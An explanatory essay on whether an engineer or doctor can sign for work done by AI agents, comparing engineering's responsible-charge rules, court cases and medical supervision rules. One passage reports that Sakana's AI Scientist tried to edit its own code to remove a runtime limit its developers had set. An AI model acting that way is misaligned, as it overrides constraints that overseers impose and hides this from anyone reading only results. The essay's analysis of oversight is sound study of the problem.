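# What it would take for a human to be in responsible charge of work done by AI agents

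## What a signature claims, and what changes when an AI agent did the work

Responsible charge is the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work that an engineer must have exercised before signing for it. The term comes from US engineering licensing, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that a licensed engineer should always be in responsible charge of engineering. Medicine has a comparable duty under other names. A senior doctor, for example, answers for an operation that a trainee performed. Both professions wrote their rules for people who supervise other people, but some of the work people now sign for comes from AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, makes its own plan and carries it out with tools over many steps. Whether a human can be in responsible charge of an agent's work depends on what the duty is for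 and on how supervising an agent differs from supervising a junior colleague.

### Why professions let one person sign for others

A town council that orders a footbridge receives drawings and calculations that none of its members can check. A patient with a scan report is in the same position. Either could pay for a second expert, but would then have to take that expert's word. The usual solution is licensing, in which a public body examines candidates, allows those who pass to sign work, and can revoke that right if they abuse it.

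Designing a footbridge takes more hours than one licensed engineer can give it, so junior engineers run the calculations, drafters prepare the drawings and specialists test the soil. If the licensed engineer had to do all of this personally, the bridge would take years and the juniors would never learn the trade. Professions therefore let many people do the work while one person, the signer, is responsible for it. The signer is whoever puts a name, seal or approval on the work and answers for it, whoever or whatever produced it. An engineer signs with a seal, a stamp declaring that the engineer was in responsible charge of the document.

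The council can infer from a seal that a named person could lose their licence if the bridge fails, and that this person was close enough to the work to know it is sound. An insurer could take on the financial risk without opening the drawings, but nobody can know that a design is sound without having worked closely with it. So the person who signs is also stating that they supervised the work, and that statement is false if they didn't.

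The council cannot check that statement either, because a seal looks the same whether it follows forty hours of supervision or four minutes. Rubber-stamping is approving work without doing the examination that the approval is supposed to certify. It can leave a client worse off than no signature would, because a client who sees a seal stops looking for other assurance.

### Five questions to put to any signature

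The question "Was this person in charge?" is too broad to test, but it can be split into five narrower questions. These apply equally to a manager's click on an approval button and an engineer's seal.

1. Did the signer direct the work? To direct it is to set the aim and to make the decisions that shape the result, or to supervise whoever makes them. An engineer who first meets the bridge as a finished set of drawings has directed nothing.
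2. Did the signer review it? Review means examining the work itself, or a sample chosen to expose errors. Reading a summary by whoever did the work falls short of that.
3. Did the signer understand it? A signer who understands a design can explain to another engineer why a beam has the depth it has, and under what conditions it would fail.
4. Did the signer have the power to change or stop it? Formal authority is only part of this. An objection that arrives after the contractor has poured the concrete comes too late to count.
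5. Did the signer have time to do all this? This one is arithmetic: the hours the signer had, set against the hours that direction, review and understanding required.

A signer who has too little time will usually fall short on the other questions too, since ten minutes is not enough to review a week's work or come to understand it. Authority is also of little use without understanding. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that a pause button on an AI agent does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that effective oversight needs adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour and timely intervention when it fails. Their list overlaps with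 the five questions but has no separate item for working hours. They address those in their advice to employers, whom they urge to assign oversight only to people who also get the time, training and authority for it.

### How an agent turns a goal into actions

An agent has two main parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, interprets the user's request and breaks it into steps. An action layer, as Passi and Singh call it, connects the model to files, programs, databases and outside services. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent in nearly the same way, as a language model combined with a general-purpose "harness" for working on code. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are examples.

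Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check every connection in a steel frame against the building code. The model must decide what "every connection" covers and which edition of the code applies. It then plans to extract the connections from the design file, calculate the load on each, compare the loads with the permitted values, and write a report. The action layer runs the first step and returns the result to the model. If the design file lacks some of the loads, the model may revise the plan, perhaps by assuming a typical value and continuing. At the end the engineer has a report and, if the software keeps one, a trace of the actions behind it.

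An agent may misread the goal when it makes a plan, and it may depart from the plan when a tool fails or information is missing. Passi and Singh call the gap between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research from the first idea to the written paper. Its developers had limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, when it should have made the experiments run faster. The edit served the goal of completing the experiment, but it also removed a constraint that the developers had imposed on purpose, and someone who read only the final result might have had no reason to suspect it.

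The case is old by the standards of the field, and better agents will fail less often. Passi and Singh still expect some failures, because the gap comes from what the user hands over. A seatbelt or a route-finder takes over an action, while an agent also takes over discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. In science, they point out, people trust a result because of its method, an agreed and often validated way of reaching it. An agent may take shortcuts, make substitutions and improvise steps, and none of these need show in the output. The same is true of the steel frame, since an assumed load looks like a calculated one in a table.

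### How an agent differs from a junior colleague

Junior engineers also use discretion, misread instructions and sometimes cut corners. Supervisors have always had to deal with this, and they can do so partly because juniors work slowly. A junior produces a few drawings a week, often near the supervisor's desk, and a supervisor who finds one bad assumption can usually catch the next before it spreads far. Agents work faster and can act across many connected systems at once, so a small mistake may spread before anyone looks.

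They also produce far more work. The newsletter Latent Space relayed Google's account of a demonstration in which 93 sub-agents, working in parallel, built a functioning computer operating system in 12 hours. They made more than 15,000 requests to the model, or about one every three seconds. A person who spent one minute on each request would need 250 hours, more than six working weeks, to review those 12 hours of work. Nobody would supervise request by request, but at this ratio a signer could not look at everything.

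Scientists already report that checking is under pressure. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 of them and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google researchers led the study, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI makes work easier to produce without making it easier to check.

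Another problem is that copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among junior engineers, who have different educations and may notice what their colleagues missed. Splitting a job between agents can also introduce errors. If one agent passes incomplete information to the next, or fails to ask for what it needs, every part can look correct while the whole is wrong.

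The usual response is reactive oversight, which means watching or approving an agent's actions and stepping in when something looks wrong. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", since the system would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. Of the five questions, that assurance addresses little beyond the power to stop the work. It also relies on the user to notice when something looks wrong, which automation bias makes less likely. This is the tendency, studied experimentally for decades, to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Passi and Singh observe that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user grows complacent. A supervisor of people can relax as a junior improves,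 but a signer overseeing an agent may relax before anyone has established that it is safe to do so.

### How much agents can do at present

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours for publicly available models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These later figures come from new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

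METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation in speed between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would become anything from about 12 to about 62 hours.

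There is also a dispute over how well such tests represent ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal task length and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which automatically marked tests leave out. METR's own results are consistent with this explanation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and its staff found none of them useful.

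The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing work a client would pay for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, a signer who approved everything the agent delivered would still sign work below that standard more than half the time.

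For a signer, the success rate matters as much as the length of the task. A 27-hour horizon means that the agent fails half of the tasks of that length, and someone has to find out which ones. METR can do so because its tasks have checkable answers. A bridge design has no answer key, so its signer has to judge whether it is right. Success at one kind of task is also weak evidence of success at another. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on the training of new models, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

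People remain in the process even at the companies that build agents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI's contribution may be growing quickly. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was calling the use of AI to improve its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The 88% figure counts changes in which a human took part, but a person can take part in a change without having reviewed or understood the rest of it.

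Ververs and colleagues studied the published accounts of four prominent programmers who adopted coding agents early, in 2025, and then surveyed a wider group in 2026. The early adopters made the architecture decisions themselves and used agents in supporting roles. By 2026 agents were doing much more of the work, but humans were still accountable for it. The study is exploratory and does not claim that its findings generalize statistically beyond its respondents. If the pattern is general, though, programmers are answering for a growing amount of work while personally doing a smaller share of it.

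There are four competing views on what should follow from this. The first applies engineering's rule that the signer must direct the work throughout and may not sign for anything an agent produced without that direction. The second, modeled on the training of doctors, is that supervision should be close when the task is risky or the agent unproven, and loosen as the agent's record improves. The third is that the signer should decide in advance what an agent may do and when it must stop and ask, and then inspect the results. The fourth, held by Passi and Singh among others, is that no individual can carry the role alone, and that responsibility should rest with the institutions that build and deploy agents.

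## Engineering's answer: direct the work from start to finish

The strictest of the four views is the official position of NSPE, a professional society, which holds that an engineer in responsible charge takes part in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer makes the engineering decisions personally, or directs and controls the people who make them. An engineer who had no part in the design and only reviews the finished drawings, however carefully, is not in responsible charge.

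The case for such a strict rule is that finished drawings leave out much of the design. Suppose the designer of the town's footbridge assumed that no maintenance vehicle would cross it. A reviewer could check every dimension and calculation and find them consistent with that assumption. The assumption itself would appear at most as a figure in a list of loads, which wouldn't show whether anyone had considered vehicles. An engineer who was involved when the designer chose the loads could have asked about them.

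Each US state licenses engineers under its own law, but the state boards write model texts together through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). Its *Model Law* (2018) defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. Its *Model Rules* (2022) turn that definition into four conditions, and the engineer must meet and document all of them. First, the client must have made the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. Second, the engineer must have supervised the preparation of the documents and had input before their completion. Third, the engineer must have reviewed the final versions. Fourth, the engineer must have had the authority to make any necessary changes, and must have made them.

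NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which issues opinions on how the society's code applies to particular situations, once set a stricter standard for sealing plans and later relaxed it. By NSPE's account, Case 86-2 concerned a firm's chief engineer who had too many projects to review each design in detail but sealed the plans anyway because he trusted the people he had hired. The board held that he could not ethically seal plans he had neither prepared nor reviewed in detail. Many engineers objected that this would put ordinary practice in breach of the code. In Case 90-6, the board settled for review "in some detail" to avoid imposing an impossible standard. The board therefore relaxed its standard because of the volume of work, even though human staff produced all of it.

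### How states test for it

Inspectors cannot observe "direct control" after the event, so states have written tests for it. The Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions*, in a text last amended in 2004, requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions on a project. Their answers must "leave little doubt" that they were proficient and involved. They must show that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them, but they need not win an argument about them. The rule also lists decisions that an engineer may not leave to others where public safety is at stake, such as which alternatives to investigate, which design standards and materials to use, and how to test the result.

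Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge*, an engineer shows responsible charge by performing substantially all of the acts it lists. These acts are easier to document than an engineer's knowledge, but a signer could perform them mechanically and still be unable to explain the design.

North Carolina used to let engineers take responsible charge only of their own employees' work. Tripp, the state board's counsel, explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that a rule in force since May 2024 dropped the word "employee", so engineers can now be in charge of subcontractors' work too. In return, engineers bear the burden of proving they were in responsible charge and must keep records that show it. Tripp also recommends a ten-question test by Stacey Smith, a former board member. One of its questions is whether the engineer spent enough time during the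 work to understand its details.

Set against the five questions from the previous section, the three states compare as follows.

| Question | Florida | Oregon | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the work? | Makes safety-relevant decisions, or approves them before implementation | Sets the method and quality controls; deals with clients | Gives direction throughout the development of the work |
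| Review it? | Can review the design at any time | Reviews designs, calculations and plans | Reviews work in progress and the final product |
| Understand it? | Answers detailed questions; knows the staff's technical abilities | No separate test | Knows the scope, limits and special requirements; answers questions |
| Power to change it? | Completely in charge of the engineering | Corrects errors and makes changes | Has and uses authority to change, reject or approve |
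| Enough time? | No test of hours | No test of hours | None in the rule, but one of Smith's questions |

Some of this is hard to apply to agents. Smith also asks whether the engineer trained the people doing the work and knows their capabilities and methods, but an engineer who uses an agent usually had no part in training the model. Florida requires the engineer to have personal knowledge of the staff's abilities. An agent's test results are a rough equivalent, but they come from other people's tasks, and the supplier may replace the model before the project ends.

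### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) calls it the textbook cautionary tale for structural engineers. The Missouri Court of Appeals gave the fullest legal account in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan ran the project under Gillum's supervision.

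In the original design, six steel rods hung from the atrium roof and ran through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below. Each walkway had its own connections to the rods, so the fourth-floor connections carried only the fourth-floor walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, found this design hard to make and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. This doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, which now had to carry both walkways. The National Bureau of Standards later found that even the original connection had only 60% of the capacity the building code required, and that the connection as built had 31%.

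Several people had a chance to notice. A technician at Gillum's firm compared the sizes and materials on the fabricator's drawings with the design, and asked Duncan about the change from one rod to two. Duncan said it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He did not examine the fourth-floor connection or sketch how its parts fitted together, although the firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections. When an architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, Duncan said yes without doing the necessary calculations. Gillum had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the relevant sheet or making sure that someone else had. The atrium roof later collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the firm to recheck the whole atrium. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

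The connection was a silent defect, an error that leaves the work looking finished and correct. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connection, while Havens thought the drawings showed one that the engineers had already designed. Rechtien observes that either could have designed it, but neither did because the drawings were so ambiguous.

Gillum argued that he wasn't responsible for the fabricator's drawings because he had no authority over its employees. The court disagreed, holding that under Missouri's statute, an engineer who seals any plans without a written disclaimer is responsible for the whole engineering project and cannot delegate that duty. It would not consider evidence that engineers customarily relied on fabricators for such connections, because custom cannot override a statute. It also held that the engineers could be disciplined once their design went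 into the building, even if the walkways had never fallen. The court upheld the revocation of both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and reversed only one finding of misconduct, which the board had never formally charged.

If nobody saw an agent's intermediate steps, the signer could offer Gillum's defence, but it would fail on the court's reasoning. The case is less clear as evidence that someone must direct the work from start to finish. The court remarked in a footnote that the original faults might not have mattered if someone had meaningfully reviewed the fabricator's drawings, so a competent review late in the work might still have saved the building.

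### When a late review is enough

Plan stamping, which means sealing drawings that the engineer neither prepared nor directed, is a disciplinary offence. Drafting the plans is not enough to justify sealing them, according to another NSPE opinion. A public agency had its own staff choose the repair method for each stretch of underground utility lines. It then hired a consulting firm to draw the plans, and afterwards asked the firm to seal them. The firm's engineer was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the engineering decisions, and the agency had not shared its data on the condition of the lines. The board held that sealing the plans would be unethical, and that the agency's own engineers should do it. An engineer who tidies up and reviews an AI agent's design, without access to the data behind it, would be in much the same position.

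The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008), was more forgiving of an engineer who joined after the plans were drawn. An architect had refused to seal plans for a warehouse and office until the client paid an extra $17,000, so the client hired Bruce Bird instead. Bird reviewed the architect's plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure and sealed every page. The licensing board suspended him for three years because he had never supervised the architect. The court reversed the decision, reasoning that an engineer can "prepare" a document without having drafted it from scratch, and that Bird had prepared the plans by reviewing them thoroughly and taking responsibility for all of them. It noted that the engineers in the Hyatt case had lost their licences for failing to review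 and check, not for failing to supervise.

*Bird* is in tension with NSPE's position, but it supports someone signing for an agent's work less than it might seem to. The court held that Missouri's supervision requirement protects the public from the work of unlicensed subordinates, and that an engineer need not supervise another licensed professional. An agent has no licence, so by that logic an engineer must supervise its work directly, as with a drafter's.

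NCEES's model rules also let a successor take over when the original engineer is unavailable, but only by performing all the professional services again, including the calculations, the research into building codes and a complete design file. The successor does not have to redo non-professional work such as drafting. The rule does not mention AI, but an engineer could treat an agent's finished design in the same way. The signature would then be sound, but the engineer would lose most of the time the agent had saved on engineering.

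### What the ethics board said about AI

In a 1990 opinion on computer-aided drafting, NSPE's ethics board named artificial intelligence as the next step and warned that engineers might use such tools as a crutch or a substitute for judgment. The board's Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, applies the code of ethics to an engineer who used AI twice on one job.

Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to deliver a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans to modify groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. For the report, Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI system, refined the prompts and received a draft. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched the web for copied phrasing, adjusted some wording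 and sealed the draft. For the plans, Engineer A put the client's information into an unfamiliar AI drafting tool that was new to the market, gave the results a cursory review and made a few adjustments for site conditions. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and omitted safety features that local regulations required.

The board held that the report "remained under Engineer A's direction and control", because Engineer A had checked it much as one would check an intern's draft. But it faulted Engineer A for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that using the drafting tool for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output. The opinion is inconsistent on whether engineers must tell clients about AI. In the discussion,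 the board holds that AI had shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure, but in the conclusion it finds no such obligation unless a contract requires it.

To explain why the plans fell short of responsible charge, the board quoted NSPE's rule against review after preparation. But Engineer A worked in a similar way on both the plans and the report, supplying the information, receiving a draft and reviewing it afterwards. If late review can never amount to responsible charge, the report should have failed too, despite the thorough checking. Otherwise, the rule is less absolute than its wording.

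One possible way to reconcile the two findings is that a review can catch more of the errors in a report than in a set of plans. A reader can check a report fact by fact. In a set of plans, much depends on how the parts fit together, and a reviewer can't find a missing safety feature by checking only what is on the page. An engineer has to know beforehand what should be there, and setting those requirements is part of directing the design. The board did not draw this distinction, but its advice is consistent with it. It compared using AI to giving an intern a problem. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints at the start, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it.

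The board also relied on hindsight, inferring an inadequate review partly from the errors that the client found. If the plans had been correct, the same cursory review might have gone unnoticed, although under the *Duncan* decision it would still have been a breach of duty.

### The demand to reproduce the output

Regulators have since tried to set out in advance what control over AI requires. The most demanding text is *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which comes from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors. Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into an AI system, use only data they have verified as accurate and complete, and keep records of inputs, processing methods and validation. They must also "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

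The engineer must be able to reproduce the output but need not do so every time, and "independently from any AI program" still allows ordinary engineering software. In effect, the demand restricts AI to work the engineer already knows how to do, but it does not limit how much of that work the engineer signs. An engineer who could reproduce any one of a thousand connection designs in a day would meet the demand for all of them, even though reproducing them all would take about four working years.

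The rule on data may be harder for agents to meet. The guideline calls for the engineer to know about any change to the data. An agent that fills in a missing load, as in the steel-frame example, breaks that condition even if the value is right. To comply, it would have to stop and ask at every gap.

Other professional bodies ask for less. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, also considers whether the professional could have produced the same result by conventional methods, but only as one of many factors in assessing risk. The advisory, which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, is stricter about understanding. Where a project involves safety or environmental risks, professionals should not rely on AI output unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind it. Read literally,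 that could exclude any large language model, since even its developers cannot fully explain how it arrives at an answer. Work assessed as high-risk also needs an independent review by a different professional.

In July 2026, the federation Engineers Europe issued *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues. It tells engineers to approve only what they understand sufficiently and can justify, and to review AI output as they would any other external input, with controls that rise with the risk. Using AI to polish text needs only a basic check, but anything that influences design decisions or formal sign-off needs verification, traceable data and assumptions, and independent review. The note does not mention taking part in the work from the start, so an engineer who first saw a design when the agent had finished it could comply with the note and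 still fall short of NSPE's position.

The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), based in Britain, has also published a position statement, which it describes as championing innovation while reinforcing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety. *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* (Traviss, 2026) reported the statement on 9 November. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly rules out AI as a replacement for a licensed engineer's judgment in a July 2024 policy (ASCE, 2024).

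None of this has changed the law much. NCEES now has a position statement on the responsible use of AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to the state's engineers in January but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). In states that have written nothing specific to AI, engineers who sign for an agent's work must meet the same test of responsible charge as for anyone else's.

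### Results that nobody could compute by hand

Engineers already seal results that they could not work out by hand. Analysis software for a large building may solve many thousands of equations at once, and no engineer repeats those calculations. If an engineer can still be in responsible charge of that work, people who hold the strict view need a reason to treat agents differently.

The software is acceptable partly because engineers can validate it. Guidance that Engineers and Geoscientists BC reprints in its advisory recommends running a program on a problem with a known answer, from a textbook or past work, or comparing its result with a hand calculation. The engineer then logs who did the test, when, and what needed correcting. A pass is informative because the program will apply the same procedure to the next building. Engineers also know the program's limits. For instance, a competent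 user knows that a program that assumes steel springs back after bending will give misleading results for a frame loaded so heavily that the steel stays bent.

The engineer can also check the software's results independently. Take one beam in a frame of a thousand members, rigidly joined to the frame at both ends. It spans 8 metres and carries an even load of 20 kilonewtons per metre. The bending moment, which measures the bending effect at a given point, varies along the beam. But equilibrium requires that the moment at mid-span plus the average of the moments at the two ends, ignoring signs, equal the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight. For this beam, that is 20 × 8² ÷ 8, or 160 kilonewton-metres. If the software's figures add up to 16, something is badly wrong, and the engineer has found it in a minute without solving the frame.

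Validation carries over least well to agents. Engineers and Geoscientists BC warn that even an AI system with fixed behaviour may react to a small change in input with an unexpectedly large change in output, and that a system that keeps learning may need validation at every use. An agent is harder still to validate because it chooses its own steps for each job, so success on a test frame shows only that it chose well that time. A success rate over many tasks does not establish that a particular design is sound. An agent's limits are also harder to state than a program's. Cortis and colleagues point out that AI output can look plausible while containing omissions or unsupported assumptions, and no manual lists when this will happen.

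The developer could take on some of the burden. NSPE argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. A developer held to those standards might have to publish the agent's known failures, and the signer could plan checks around them. But the developer still could not validate a procedure before the agent invents it.

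Independent checks carry over much better, because forces must balance whether a person or an agent did the calculation. But these checks can only test whether a result is consistent with its inputs. If the agent assumed a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre when the correct load was 30, its figures would still add up to 160 and pass. The correct value is 240, so the beam could be a third too weak.

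The strict view is most persuasive here. Such a check cannot cover choices like the loads, the design standard and the method of analysis, but Florida's rule requires the engineer to make or approve most of these choices before anyone acts on them. An engineer could make them, let an agent prepare the model and run validated software, and then check the results. The agent would do most of the calculation and drafting, but it would have to wait for the engineer at every decision that affects safety, and a complex design has many of them. The work could go no faster than the engineer could decide, and firms will press for a looser rule, as they did after Case 86-2.

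## Medicine's answer: grade the supervision by risk and proven ability

Residents, as qualified doctors in specialist training are called in the US, examine patients, order tests and operate, often while the senior doctor responsible for the case is somewhere else. Under NSPE's strict rule, the senior doctor would have to make or approve every decision that affects safety, so residents would finish their training without having made one on their own. Hospitals therefore use graded supervision, which is closer or looser depending on the risk of the task and the resident's proven ability. A surgeon may stand beside a resident for the hard part of an operation, but hear about the same resident's clinic patients only after each visit.

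A signer who supervised AI agents this way would still be responsible for all the work, as a senior doctor is, but would spend time mainly where it was likely to prevent harm.

### What Medicare pays a supervisor to do

The most detailed rules come from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. It pays a senior doctor's fee for work that a resident did only if the senior doctor took enough part in it. The conditions are in the eCFR's *Part 415*, the government's online text of the regulation. They govern payment and do not define the standard of care, so a surgeon who breaks them may have to return the fee even if the patient was treated well, and meeting them does not rule out negligence. But they set out, in terms an auditor can check, when a supervisor has to be present.

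For surgery and other complex or high-risk procedures, section 415.172 requires the teaching physician to be present during all critical portions and immediately available the rest of the time. In surgery, the teaching physician may be absent while the resident opens and closes the patient. When a resident uses an endoscope, a camera on a tube, the teaching physician must be present for the entire viewing, presumably because an abnormality could appear at any point.

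According to UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations*, the surgeon decides which portions of an operation are critical, and Medicare pays for no more than two overlapping operations. The surgeon knows the patient and is well placed to judge, but may also want to be in the other operating room. The record can also be weak evidence that the doctor was present. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, allows doctors under certain conditions to document their part with a macro, a command that inserts preset text. An auditor cannot tell from that text whether the doctor stood at the operating table or only clicked, as insurers' doctors did when they denied claims in bulk.

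Anaesthesia has a rule of its own, section 415.110. One anaesthesiologist may direct up to four anaesthetics at the same time while a nurse anaesthetist or another qualified person stays with each patient. For every patient, the anaesthesiologist must:

1. examine and evaluate the patient beforehand;
2. prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
3. take part personally in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them where these apply;
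4. make sure that a qualified person carries out whatever the anaesthesiologist does not;
5. monitor the anaesthetic at frequent intervals;
6. remain physically present and available for emergencies;
7. provide the care the patient needs afterwards.

The anaesthesiologist must also personally record that all this happened. The rule requires the supervisor to give direction at the start and be present at the dangerous moments, but allows them to be elsewhere for much of the procedure. It limits the supervisor's span of control, which is the number of workers or cases that one supervisor handles at the same time, and has no test of hours.

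Primary care clinics get more freedom under section 415.174. For visits of low or moderate complexity, a resident with more than six months of training may see patients without the teaching physician in the room. The teaching physician may direct at most four residents at once, must have no other responsibilities while doing so, and must be close enough to help immediately. The teaching physician and the resident review the patient's history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment during each visit or right after it, so they can still change the treatment while the patient may still be in the building.

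The loosest rule covers X-rays and other diagnostic tests. Under section 415.180, Medicare pays if a physician other than a resident either interpreted the test or reviewed the resident's interpretation, so a senior radiologist can wait to look at a scan until the resident has interpreted it. The radiologist can't just countersign, because Medicare's claims manual requires them to have looked at the images as well as the resident's report.

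This is the kind of late review that NSPE rejects for engineering drawings. It can work for a scan because the radiologist can reread the same images the resident had. Some agent work can be reviewed the same way. If an agent sorts photographs of cracks in concrete, an engineer can look at the photographs. A bridge design is different because a reviewer would have to reconstruct the site data, the assumed loads and the options the agent rejected.

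### How residents earn independence

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programmes, recognises three levels of supervision in its Common Program Requirements. Under direct supervision, the supervisor is with the resident for the key portions of the encounter or follows it live through a video or audio link. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly, but is not watching. The loosest level is oversight, in which the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents must start under direct supervision.

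The programme's director and teaching staff decide how much authority each resident has, and time served is not enough on its own to earn more. A committee reviews every resident's evaluations at least twice a year against milestones for the specialty. This authority also depends on the task and the patient. A third-year resident might run a clinic with little supervision but need a surgeon close by for a procedure they have done only twice.

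Programmes must also specify when a resident has to contact the supervisor, and residents must know the limits of their authority. Looser supervision depends heavily on both, because a supervisor asleep at home relies on the resident to notice that a patient is getting worse, recognise that they can't handle the problem themselves, and call.

### A legal limit on speed

None of the engineering rules from Florida, Oregon or North Carolina sets a minimum number of hours. US law does limit speed in one branch of medicine, the reading of Pap smears. A specialist called a cytotechnologist examines these samples of cervical cells under a microscope for cancer and precancerous changes. Most smears are normal, so a screener who hurries will still be right most of the time. A missed abnormality is a silent defect, because a report of "normal" gives nobody a reason to look again.

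In November 1987, The Wall Street Journal exposed "Pap mills", laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush, as Paxton (2010) recounts in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. California already barred laboratories from requiring screeners to read more than 75 slides a day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, many laboratories got round this limit by paying per slide, so that screeners volunteered to read more. The president of the state's association of cytotechnologists estimated that about 150 cytotechnologists in the Los Angeles area had two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

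One California laboratory, Central Pathology, was handling nearly 700,000 Pap smears a year when the state shut it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Closed by State Told to Pay for New Pap Tests* reported that inspectors re-examined 1,103 of its smears and alleged errors in 234, or 21%, compared with an industry average of about 5%. The laboratory required full-time screeners to read 100 slides a day and paid them a dollar for each case beyond that. The state ordered the laboratory to offer new tests to hundreds of thousands of women whose results it had reported as normal. In its defence, the company said its inspection record had been perfect for 27 years.

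Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, partly because of such press coverage, according to the CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. The cytology rule that followed, section 493.1274 in the eCFR, closed the gaps in California's law. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory they work for, and they must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may read 50. The limit of 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener within that maximum, based on the screener's accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months.

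The amount of review under the rule also depends on what the screener found. A supervisor confirms the result of every Pap smear in which the screener saw abnormal or reactive cells. A senior colleague re-examines at least 10% of the cases that the screener called negative, and does so before the laboratory reports them. The sample includes randomly chosen cases and cases from patients at higher risk.

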